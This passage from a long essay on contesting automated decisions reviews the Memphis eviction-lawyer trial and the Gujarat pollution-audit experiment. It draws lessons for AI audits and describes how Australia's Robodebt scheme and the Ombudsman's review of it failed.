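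Greiner and colleagues saw a precedent in two experiments that offered lawyers to juveniles, which Stapleton and Teitelbaum published in 1972. In one court, which Stapleton and Teitelbaum called Zenith, the offer cut the share of young people found delinquent from 56% to 40%. In the other, which they called Gotham, it had no discernible effect. Gotham's proceedings were informal and centered on the judge, who could discourage lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights.

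A company's complaints desk may be more like Gotham than Zenith. Its staff decide what to ask, what counts as evidence and when to close the file, and no outside judge rules on objections. An advocate's skill at objecting helps little there unless the case can move to a forum with rules.

### Memphis with and without rental aid

Caspi and Rafkin's trial was larger than any of these and took place where a lawyer seemed least likely to help. In the county around Memphis, Tennessee, 91% of landlords in eviction cases had lawyers and 5% of tenants did. Any amount of unpaid rent can lead to eviction there, and a tenant can't use the landlord's failure to make repairs as a defence unless she gave notice before withholding the rent. Samuel Robinson, the Tennessee tenant whose AI-assisted appeal failed, had no legal defence for much the same reason.

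The Works, a local housing nonprofit, advertised free legal help, partly by sending postcards to every address with an eviction filing. In a lottery, 307 tenants won an offer of a lawyer, while another 833 received only an email with basic information about their rights. Most tenants in the trial were Black women with an income of about $1,400 a month and rent of nearly $1,000.

Within 180 days, courts had issued eviction judgments against 61% of the tenants who were not offered a lawyer. Having a lawyer lowered that rate by 22.5 percentage points. It also reduced the average amount that courts ordered tenants to pay by $1,196, from $2,311, and raised the share of cases that the landlord formally dropped or settled by 17 percentage points.

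For the first ten months, these lawyers could also help their clients get emergency rental aid. The county had about $100 million of pandemic money for tenants who had fallen behind, and a typical payment covered the overdue rent plus another month. Payments stopped at the end of 2022, halfway through the study, but the lottery for lawyers continued.

| | Rental aid available (March–December 2022) | No rental aid (January–November 2023) |
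|---|---|---|
| Tenants in the trial | 674 | 466 |
| Judgment within 180 days, without an offer | 57% | 67% |
| Effect of a lawyer on judgments within 30 days | −39 points | −19 points |
| Effect of a lawyer on judgments within 180 days | −37 points | −8 points |
| Effect of a lawyer on postponements of the case | +33 points | +38 points |

Without rental aid, the lawyers still won postponements and prevented quick judgments, but most of the benefit had gone after six months. The remaining 8-point reduction is not distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from a 21.5-point reduction to a 5.5-point increase. Lawyers may still have had a useful lasting effect that could not be confirmed in the smaller sample. The drop in their effectiveness is much clearer, at 28.7 points with a standard error of 9.7.

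The end of rental aid in January 2023 was not randomised, so something else could have changed at the same time. Caspi and Rafkin therefore used only the earlier period to estimate how much of the lawyers' effect came through the aid. An offer of a lawyer raised a tenant's chance of receiving aid by 24 percentage points. When they adjusted for who received it, the effect of an offer on judgments fell from 20.8 points to 13.9 with the simplest method and to about 9 with the most flexible one. After the aid ended, the effect was 4.2 points. The aid thus accounts for between 41% and 72% of the difference between the two periods, provided that tenants who received it did not differ from other tenants in ways the data don't capture.

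*The Effects of Legal Assistance on Evictions* (2023), the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, shows that Caspi and Rafkin registered their plan to compare the two periods on 21 December 2022, before the payments stopped. This is some reassurance, though they had already seen some early court results. They also disclose that The Works paid for part of the research and that Rafkin's partner directed its rental aid work for some of the trial. A finding that rental aid matters suits an organisation that works on it, but the researchers had full editorial control, and the outcomes come from court records, which neither they nor The Works wrote.

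By May 2026 the paper was still unpublished and some of its numbers had changed, but the pattern was the same. In Proof Over Precedent's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), a podcast interview, Caspi said that in the first period 63% of tenants without an offer had a judgment after 180 days, compared with 20% of those with a lawyer. In the second period, the two groups looked the same after 180 days. He explained that lawyers need tools, such as a postponement that delayed the case until rental assistance arrived, and the prospect of faster payment, which persuaded landlords to drop the case.

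Tenants needed more than the money. Other research has found that rental aid by itself has only small effects on evictions. The Works also gave about 200 people a call from a social worker or law student, who coached them but did not go to court or speak to the landlord, and Caspi said that this was not enough. This evidence is weak because the group was small and many of the calls came long after the court process, but it fits the idea that somebody had to ask the court for time and convince the landlord that a payment was coming.

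Rental aid may also explain why earlier trials had different results. In a New York trial from 1993–94, an offer of a lawyer cut the rate of judgments by about 20 percentage points, and Rafkin noted in the interview that those lawyers could also negotiate for emergency rent money. When he and Caspi combined the existing studies, the availability of this money explained a little over half of the variation in results. The explanation is promising but not established, because there are only a handful of studies and they differ in many other ways.

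These results suggest that an advocate contesting an AI system's decision will achieve little unless a remedy is available. Somebody must be able to reverse the decision, pay compensation or correct the record, and must have a reason to do it. The model in the first section represents this as p, the chance that an objection leads to a correction. OpenAI caps its liability, and the cap can be as low as $100, which leaves an advocate little to bargain for. A right to an explanation, like the one in the EU's AI Act, helps an advocate find the error but doesn't by itself oblige anyone to fix it.

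Greiner, who hosted the interview, pointed out that legislators could give tenants more legal defences for their lawyers to use. The equivalent for automated decisions might be a rule that a decision lapses unless a human official can justify it, so that the official would have to do some work whenever an advocate objected.

### What tenants would give up for a lawyer

Tenants still placed a high value on having a lawyer after the rental aid ended. Caspi and Rafkin asked 227 applicants to choose between a lawyer and various sums of cash, and carried out some of the choices to give people a reason to answer truthfully. On average, applicants valued a lawyer at about $691, while The Works was paying $250 to $325 per case. About 42% preferred a lawyer to $1,000, which was most of a month's income for many of them.

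A high price is poor evidence of quality for a credence good like legal help, which buyers struggle to judge even after using it, and the applicants overrated the lawyers. They expected the share of tenants with judgments against them to be about 22 percentage points lower among those with a lawyer, but the actual gap in that period was about 2 points. Applicants who trusted the lawyers more also valued them more. Trust was measured with a game in which applicants could give money to a lawyer and hope to get some back.

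But mistaken hopes don't seem to explain most of the $691, because Caspi and Rafkin's estimate was still more than $600 after they adjusted for those hopes and for careless answers. When they asked what a lawyer would do, 63% of applicants said reduce stress, 56% said negotiate with the landlord, and only 39% said beat the landlord in court. One tenant, who used a wheelchair, knew that he would have to leave because the new owners had raised the rent. His case would appear as a loss in court records, but his lawyer's delays gave him time to find an accessible flat and avoid homelessness, and he said he would have chosen that over $1,000.

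An AI adviser could probably provide some of this comfort for almost nothing, and users might value it highly. But we could not judge from their satisfaction whether the adviser had improved their chances. The reassurance could even lead a client to miss a deadline.

### Knowledge of the law, or a court that feels watched

If Memphis lawyers had few legal arguments to make, legal expertise may not be the main thing lawyers provide. Sociologist Rebecca Sandefur's *Elements of Professional Expertise* draws on 17 earlier studies, covering about 18,000 cases, to compare three things a lawyer might contribute: knowledge of the law, knowledge of procedure, and what she calls relational expertise, which is skill at dealing with the people in the system.

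Knowledge of the law explained surprisingly little of the lawyers' advantage over people who represented themselves. Lawyers helped most by guiding people through procedures that are simple for a lawyer, and by being present, which helped courts follow their own rules. In the University of Illinois's account of the research, Sandefur says that courts with very large caseloads, such as many eviction and immigration courts, often become "lawless". They stop applying their own procedures and rules of evidence, and when a lawyer arrives on the weaker side, everyone considers using them again.

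Most of the studies Sandefur combined were not randomised, so they are open to the objection that lawyers choose their cases. To deal with this, she used a bounding method, which gives a range of effects the data allow instead of a single estimate. This makes her conclusion more cautious, but it can't replace random assignment. According to Jotwell, a journal of reviews by legal scholars, the analysis also does not separate different types of lawyer.

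The Memphis trial offers a little support from randomised data. Two of the lawyers were full-time staff who regularly handled evictions. The other 14 came from fields such as personal injury and estate law and had brief training. The specialists' clients had somewhat fewer judgments, but the difference was not statistically significant. The specialists did get many more postponements, a routine procedural step, even though the training told the others to file for one before doing anything else.

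A cheap advocate, even an AI chatbot, might therefore provide much of what an unrepresented person lacks if it reliably files the right form on time. Caspi similarly said in the interview that limited legal help may be enough for a tenant, without a lawyer for the whole case, if the postponement is the essential part.

The second part of Sandefur's finding is harder to apply to automated decisions. A busy judge who sees a lawyer can slow down and apply rules he already knows, but a scoring program runs the same calculation whether or not an advocate is involved. An advocate's presence changes the result only if it sends the case to a person who is willing to depart from the score. A chatbot's letter may not make a person look more closely either, since a clerk who receives hundreds of them will soon stop treating each one as a sign that the case is unusual.

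Following the rules may not be enough. The lawless courts neglected sound rules, but a program can follow its rules perfectly and still be wrong because the rules or the data are wrong. An advocate has to know how the program works to show this, so technical knowledge may matter more here than legal knowledge does in an eviction court. It is also harder to obtain. A tenant can read in the landlord's lawsuit what he accuses her of, but a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may never learn which part of her application counted against her.

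### People who never reach the lawyer

Every tenant in these trials had already asked for help or responded to outreach. Washington State guarantees lawyers to low-income tenants facing eviction, yet many never get one. *From Policy to Practice* (von Geldern, 2026) reports interviews with 23 tenants who had judgments against them before they got legal help. The interviews suggest that the eviction process was the main obstacle. Tenants had to understand the papers, meet the deadlines and cope with the fear before they met the person who was supposed to help them do so.

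Von Geldern also tested a remedy by sending a randomly chosen group a postcard that explained the hearing. More of them attended, and slightly more were screened for a free lawyer, but the postcard had no statistically significant effect on how their cases ended. An advocate who contests automated decisions and waits for clients to apply will also miss everyone who doesn't know that a computer program was involved.

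Offering every tenant a lawyer has side effects that a small lottery can't detect, because tenants with and without the offer rent in the same market. After New York City introduced free lawyers for tenants, listed rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years, according to *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024). Landlords who expect evictions to cost more may raise rents for all tenants. In Abramson's model of the rental market, published in *The Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Policies* (2026), stronger protections against eviction make housing less secure overall for this reason, while rental aid makes it more secure because fewer tenants fall behind on rent.

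An AI company that faced many well-argued appeals could likewise raise its prices or stop serving risky customers. Unlike a landlord whose tenant can't pay, it could also correct the fault that causes the appeals, which would help people who never complained.

### Advocates with aims of their own

Individual cases may not push a company to fix a program that makes the same mistake thousands of times, because settling with the few people who have advocates can be cheaper. An advocate who wants to stop the mistake has to turn down such settlements, as Galanter recommended, but her client may prefer the money.

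Derrick Bell, a law professor who had litigated school desegregation cases for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, described this conflict in *Serving Two Masters* (1976). Civil rights lawyers had won the major cases against segregated schools and then sought racially balanced schools, often through busing. By the 1970s, some Black parents had come to care more about better teaching in the schools their children already attended than about racial balance. Bell argued that the lawyers kept pursuing balance partly because they believed in it and partly because the organisations and donors supporting them did. Most of the cases were class actions, so the lawyers represented thousands of families who had never chosen them.

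The lawyers made the serious counterargument that separate schools had been unequal for generations, and that a constitutional right should not depend on how many of its holders want to enforce it at a given moment. Bell's point holds even if the lawyers were right about the schools, because the parents who disagreed had few ways to make their own lawyers listen.

The trials give smaller examples of the same problem. A legal aid office that measured itself by how many judgments it prevented would have seen little use in helping the Memphis man who needed time to find an accessible flat. A clinic that prepared every unemployment appeal with great care might have done more for its students' education than for a claimant who needed the money that month.

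A group that contests AI decisions will also have funders and a cause. It may look for the client whose case would set the best precedent and pass over someone with an ordinary grievance and a good chance of a refund. An AI advocate has a similar problem, since the company that built it may prefer quick settlements or sell other services to the opposing firm. A client who hires her own lawyer can dismiss him if she notices a conflict of interest, but a member of a class action usually can't. Someone using a free chatbot can stop using it but can't find out whose interests shaped its advice.

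## Auditors paid by the firms they inspect

Investors and brokerage firms share the choice of an arbitrator, but a company that needs an audit usually chooses and pays the auditor itself. An auditor who reports bad news may therefore lose the client to one who doesn't. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when the company controls neither the choice nor the payment. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on audits of 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

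### Readings just below the limit

Gujarat's High Court created the audits in 1996 because inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, a plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited in three different seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state's Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed new certificates every two years and couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could decertify auditors who filed false readings, and plants that submitted no audit risked closure.

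Yet the board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

To check the auditors' readings, Duflo and colleagues sent staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same spots. The gap between the two sets of readings was especially large for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

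| Particulate readings at plants under the ordinary system | Auditors | Engineering colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 93% | 41% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the colleges' readings did not. Both sets would have clustered there if plants had cleaned up only as far as the law required, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors did, so some auditors made clean plants look dirtier than they were. These auditors had probably written down a number slightly under the limit, which was cheaper than measuring and looked less suspicious than a very low one.

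Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limits, while the auditors reported about 85%. If auditors never failed a clean reading, about 34% of their passes were false. Before opening any report, the board would have known that 44% of readings broke the limit, so a pass gave it very little information.

### Four changes at once

In 2009 and 2010, about half of the plants, chosen by lottery, used a new system. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, so the plant couldn't choose a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. The auditor's fee came from a central pool that the researchers had raised. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work and didn't depend on the result.

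Engineering colleges also re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days later. Auditors knew this could happen but not where or when. The colleges never audited plants of this class, so they had no clients among them to protect.

In the second year, the researchers began paying auditors according to how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

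Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured a sample of plants under both systems. The new system had cut false reports of compliance by 81%. By the same calculation as before, about 8% of its passes were false, compared with 34% under the old system. Some auditors under the new system were still misreporting readings. Audits there put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, while the colleges' measurements put only 14% in that band.

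About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% drop. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, since the same plants had histories of violations.

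The share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. When the board's own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10% of cases. It did so in over 70% of cases when the reading was more than ten times the limit. Tenants' lawyers in Memphis similarly achieved much more while they had rental aid to bargain with.

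The new system also did not bring in plants that avoided audits. About 30% of plants in each group filed no report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the old system the plants that didn't file included some of the worst polluters.

### Which changes mattered

Every plant in the new system got random assignment of auditors, pooled payment and re-measurement together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People sometimes cite it as evidence for one of them alone. For example, *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which applies the result to AI audits, attributes the improvement in accuracy to who paid the auditors.

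The changes probably depended on one another. If auditors had been paid from a pool but plants had still chosen them, a reputation for leniency would still have brought them work. If they had been assigned at random but paid the old fee, they could not have afforded to take the measurements. If they had been paid more but nobody had re-measured, they could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing numbers.

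In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come from better firms joining the scheme, or from firms having more money in general, which would have improved their work at all their plants.

Separate but weaker evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonuses began. The plants are unlikely to have suddenly become dirtier, so the auditors had probably become more honest. But the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses began, and something else may have changed that January.

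The bonus was also fairly small. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who started taking real measurements spent about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the least accurate. A typical auditor would still have made more money by inventing the numbers. Fear of losing the certificate or a place in the scheme may have provided the rest of the incentive to measure. The researchers specified no such penalty for inaccuracy, but auditors could reasonably have expected one once someone was checking their work.

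The regulator adopted much of the package. J-PAL reports that since March 2015 software has randomly assigned auditors to plants across Gujarat, and that plants pay a fixed price. The experiment lasted only two years, though, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who re-measure could eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

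### Capture and the evidence for it

The economist George Stigler offered the best-known theory of why overseers end up serving the companies they oversee. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually obtains regulation for itself and that the rules operate mainly for its benefit. A favourable rule may be worth a great deal of money to a few companies. It costs the public more in total, but each person loses too little to bother finding out about it. The industry can also offer politicians the votes and money they need.

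One of Stigler's examples is a pair of weight limits from the early 1930s, when railways were losing business to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and so did not compete with the trains, but only 7,000 if it served two or more. Economists now call such industry influence regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase.

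Stigler thought it was useless to preach to regulators who favoured an industry. He wanted to change their political support and reward them for something other than their services to the companies. The flat fee in Gujarat made the second change for auditors.

Capture can also happen without money. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which regulators deal with an industry so often that they begin to think as it does, perhaps without noticing. An overseer can also depend on the industry for information. Gujarat's board was responsible for about 20,000 plants and was willing to punish them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants studied. But it didn't believe the audits, so it couldn't use them to decide which plants to punish.

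The same audit firms in Gujarat reported differently under the two systems at the same time, so a shared outlook with industry was probably not the main problem. An auditor who had absorbed the industry's view of pollution would presumably have taken it to every plant, whoever was paying. Loyalty to particular clients is harder to rule out, because random assignment broke up those relationships and also changed the incentives.

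Carpenter and Moss's main complaint is that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. Stigler held that we should infer a regulation's real purpose from its effects. But almost any regulation benefits somebody, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. Historians have given much weight to an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney assured a railway president that the new federal railway commission would come to share the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss note that this was a prediction, not evidence of what the commission later did. In their book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they call weak evidence an "open secret" in the field.

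Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that others could challenge, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately helped cause that shift. This standard may be too strict. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that Carpenter and Moss themselves admit that probably no case meets it without controversy. Companies rarely write down that they are corrupting an overseer, and cultural capture may involve no deliberate act.

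The evidence against Gujarat's auditors comes unusually close to proving capture. The legal limits serve as a measure of the public interest, and the colleges' readings show how inaccurate the auditors' reports were. There is no record of a plant asking for a false number, but plants were buying audits for less than the cost of the measurements, and false passes became much rarer once plants could no longer choose their auditors. Most claims of capture lack such a comparison because nobody has tested the same regulator under two sets of incentives.

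Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having. The distinction matters because people who find capture often conclude that the regulation should be abolished. Gujarat's plants likewise asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up. The court refused, and the experiment later showed that audits could be made much more accurate.

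Honest auditors may not be enough if the regulator is captured. India's national audit rules, introduced in August 2025, also assign auditors at random. But Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out that when a government official's report conflicts with the auditor's, the official's prevails if the official gives written reasons and a senior colleague approves. The rules also don't require anyone to publish the audits. An official who favoured a plant could therefore overrule an accurate report, and the people living nearby might never learn of it.

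### What can be re-measured in an AI system

Re-measurement worked in Gujarat because a second team could repeat a reading in the same place with the same equipment at modest cost. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proved little, but an auditor whose readings were consistently lower than the colleges' was almost certainly at fault. The pollution limit was also a fixed number, so nobody could dispute what counted as a pass.

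AI audits can have some of these advantages. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) advises making an audit's scope and goals as precise as possible, so that its results are clearer. The closest equivalent to a pollution reading is probably a benchmark result, which is a model's score on a fixed set of test questions. If a second team gives the same questions to the same version of the model with the same settings, it should get roughly the same score. Repeating the test this way would expose an auditor who made up the score, but it would not expose a bad test. For example, if the model saw the answers during training, both teams would get the same inflated score.

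A second team can also check an error rate, if it can find out which outputs were wrong. Suppose an auditor reports that a system makes mistakes in 5% of cases, and the second team checks 400 cases at random. If the auditor is right, the team should find about 20 mistakes, and has only about a 2% chance of finding 30 or more. If the true rate is 10%, that chance is about 96%. So a team that disputes the report when it finds 30 or more mistakes will catch most auditors who report half the true error rate, and will seldom accuse an honest one.

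Whoever re-checks an audit needs cases from the system that people use. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, but the colleges that re-checked the audits arrived unannounced. An AI company could similarly give its auditor a more cautious version of a model than it gives its customers.

Rare failures are much harder to check. If a system does something dangerous once in 100,000 outputs, a sample of 400 has a 0.4% chance of including one. The re-checker would need about 300,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the system produced a million outputs a day, it would fail about ten times daily.

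Even when a second measurement is possible, it sometimes doesn't settle anything. The housing clinic used legal judgement to review the tenant's nine claims and kept one, but another competent clinic might have kept two. Their disagreement would not show which clinic was wrong, so it would be unfair to dock either one's pay for inaccuracy. In a fairness audit, two teams may agree exactly on how often a hiring program rejects men and women but disagree about how large a gap is acceptable. A sample of past outputs also cannot establish how a model would behave in a situation that has never arisen.

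Who appoints and pays the auditor matters more for these properties, because an auditor who cheats is harder to catch. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) expects fewer conflicts of interest if a public body appoints private auditors, but warns of delays and possibly less access to evidence. An auditor may also sell other services to the company it audits. Choosing auditors at random helps only if the people in the pool are independent, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it. The Gujarat experiment can't show how well independent appointment and pay would work without re-measurement, because each plant had both or neither.

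Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman in which an employer tests a monitor by secretly changing something at random and seeing whether the monitor reports it. A regulator might also test an AI auditor this way, by hiding a known flaw in a copy of a model before the audit. An auditor who missed the flaw or kept quiet about it could not claim that the answer was a matter of opinion. But the regulator can only plant the kinds of flaw it already knows how to make, and an auditor who finds all of those may still miss other kinds.

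## Robodebt: an automated debt scheme, an ombudsman and a legal aid office

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare payments. Many of them owed much less than the demand, or nothing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal departments, examined the scheme twice and did not stop it. We might have expected the office to speak more freely than Gujarat's auditors, who depended on the plants they inspected for their income, because an ombudsman earns no fees from the body under investigation. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded law office in one state, sued on behalf of two women, and the government gave in within ten months.

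### How averaging created debts

Australian unemployment and student payments depend on what a recipient earns each fortnight, but the tax office's record of her wages usually covers a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, had long compared that record with the earnings she reported. If the two didn't match, the department asked her to explain, and if she couldn't, it could get her pay records from her employer. This took a lot of work. Acting Ombudsman Richard Glenn reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) that the department found about 300,000 mismatches a year and investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious.

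Robodebt removed most of the work of reviewing a person's income. The program divided her annual pay equally among the fortnights of the job and treated the average as her income, unless she entered her real earnings for each fortnight. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews this way in 2016–17.

This example uses invented figures and a simplified benefit to show how the program could bill someone who owed nothing. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight (all sums are in Australian dollars) and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings over $100. A student works full time in a shop for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, earning $2,000 in each. The shop then has no shifts for her but keeps her as an employee. She claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no income, and receives $6,500, exactly the amount the law allows.

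The tax record shows $26,000 from a job that lasted all year. The program divides this by 26 and gets an income of $1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled her to much less:

$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

It therefore bills her for an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850. A 10% penalty brings the total to $6,435.

Glenn pointed out that averaging can also work in the recipient's favour. But people mostly claim benefits when they are earning least, so their average for the year is likely to be higher than their real income at those times. Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated by hand. This emerged from a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, and is reported in the Attorney-General's Department's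 *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

### Why recipients had to disprove their debts

In its first letters, Centrelink asked people to confirm their income but did not clearly explain that the program might average it. Glenn describes a security guard, Mr S, who said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. The annual figure on his screen was correct, so he accepted it, and Centrelink billed him $3,777. After he disputed the debt and gave more detail about his earnings, Centrelink cut it to zero. Another complainant had payslips and a diary of her hours but couldn't work out how to enter them. Her debt fell from $2,203 to $332 after a specialist looked at the payslips.

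People like these knew roughly what they had earned. They couldn't see the step that turned a correct annual figure into a false debt, and even those who suspected it needed old records to prove it. The scheme checked income as far back as 2010–11, but the tax office asks people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. Some employers had closed or changed hands. Centrelink could still legally demand records from employers, but it had stopped doing so for these debts and expected recipients, who had no such power, to find the evidence.

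Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), two lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid, call this a reverse onus in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*. Normally, someone who claims a debt has to prove it. Under Robodebt, the averaged figure stood unless the recipient disproved it, even if she had lost her payslips, misunderstood the website or never received the letter because it went to an old address. In its first version, the scheme added the penalty to about 72% of debts. The government could also take a recipient's tax refund or send debt collectors, who worked on commission. Only 1.1% of debts received a formal internal review, and the reviewers often averaged the income again.

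### A fixed rule, not a learned model

Robodebt applied a fixed rule written by people rather than one learned from data, so the same figures always produced the same debt. This made it much easier to oversee than a language model or a hiring program trained on past decisions. Anyone who knew the rule could check a debt with a calculator, and a lawyer could compare the rule with the legislation without seeing any code. One case could also discredit every debt that rested on an average alone, because if an average couldn't prove one of those debts, it couldn't prove the others.

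A learned model may reject two people for different reasons that nobody has written down. An advocate who proves that one rejection was wrong may have proved little about the next, and the developer may have replaced the model before a court hears the case. The legal aid office's success against Robodebt is therefore weak evidence that it could successfully challenge a learned model. The other overseers' failure is more worrying, because they only had to question some simple arithmetic. The reverse onus could also make any automated system hard to challenge.

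### What the departments told the Ombudsman

The Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about the scheme in the three months to January 2017, and published its report that April. The investigation led the department to limit the automatic penalty and begin sending its initial letters by registered post. Glenn called the letters confusing and said it was unfair to make people find evidence from several years earlier. He noted that the department had never modelled how many of its debts were too high, and suggested that it check a large sample, including debts of people who had never replied.

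But Glenn also concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" when it made each decision. The student's debt of $5,850 is accurate in this sense, because someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight would owe that amount. The important question was whether the law let the department assume that she earned $1,000 every fortnight.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, had addressed that question in 2014. They advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The Attorney-General’s Department summarises what the Royal Commission found about how officials kept this from the Ombudsman:

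- On 16 January 2017, Social Services officials who knew about the advice met the Ombudsman's staff and did not mention it. The department then asked one of its authors for a new opinion. Under pressure, she wrote that averaging could be justified as a last resort.
- On 19 February, the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis of averaging. The department withheld the 2014 advice.
- Human Services had meanwhile given the office a ministerial briefing from 2015 that mentioned changing the law, so the office asked Social Services about it.
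- On 1 March, Social Services sent both opinions, and falsely explained that Human Services had adjusted the process to deal with the earlier concerns.

By March, the Ombudsman's office had the most important document and a misleading account of it. Its staff drafted a passage on whether the scheme was legal, but left it out of the report. The office could have compelled the departments to explain the inconsistencies, taken its own legal advice or tried to get the question before a tribunal. The Royal Commission criticised it for not doing so.

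The departments also influenced the report. Human Services officials treated its contents as negotiable, and there is no evidence that anyone at the Ombudsman's office corrected them. The head of Social Services wrote a letter asserting that the scheme met legal requirements, without checking whether it did. Glenn gave the letter substantial weight and printed it as an appendix, and both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme.

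The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's verdict that the 2017 investigation "did more harm than good". A misleading approval can be worse than none, because officials can cite it to their critics.

Much the same happened in 2019. Michael Manthorpe, by then the Ombudsman, drafted a follow-up report with a section on legality. The head of Human Services told him the legal position was "not uncertain", and that his comments might prejudice a court case that Victoria Legal Aid had just brought. Manthorpe removed the section. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised Human Services that the woman suing had good prospects of success, but the department did not correct what it had told him. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) then announced that the departments had made "significant progress" on his office's earlier recommendations.

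The Ombudsman's office has a reasonable defence, because its investigators asked for the legal advice and officials deceived them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer that official for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court. It cleared another official whom the Royal Commission had also blamed.

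The office also understood much of what was wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* identifies changes in how the department found facts and in the quality of information it would accept. But in his report Glenn thanked the department for its cooperation, and the office kept relying on that cooperation after it had reason for doubt.

### Tribunal rulings that the public never saw

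A recipient could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's report, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He set the debt aside and directed the department to recalculate it from fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain.

A department lawyer concluded there were no grounds for an appeal, and the department did not bring one, but it kept averaging other people's incomes. Other tribunal members also set debts aside. Some accepted averaging, however, and the department used the disagreement to justify ignoring the rulings against it.

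The tribunal did not publish its first-tier rulings, and those rulings did not bind anyone deciding a later case. The Ombudsman's office apparently didn't know about them. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal to the second tier would have made them public. In 2018, Social Services dropped an appeal against another ruling after an internal memo warned that the appeal would make the question of illegality public.

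Galanter described frequent litigants who settle cases to avoid a bad precedent. The department could avoid a precedent at even lower cost by losing in private. If 1% of people challenge debts of equal size and all of them win, the government keeps 99% of the money. Later applicants couldn't cite rulings they had never seen, and other tribunal members couldn't infer anything from the lack of appeals because the department did not tell them about the rulings.

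### The Masterton and Amato cases

Victoria Legal Aid could see that the problem went beyond individual mistakes, because calls from people with Robodebt letters had quadrupled. Its lawyers wanted a higher court to issue a ruling that the government could not ignore.

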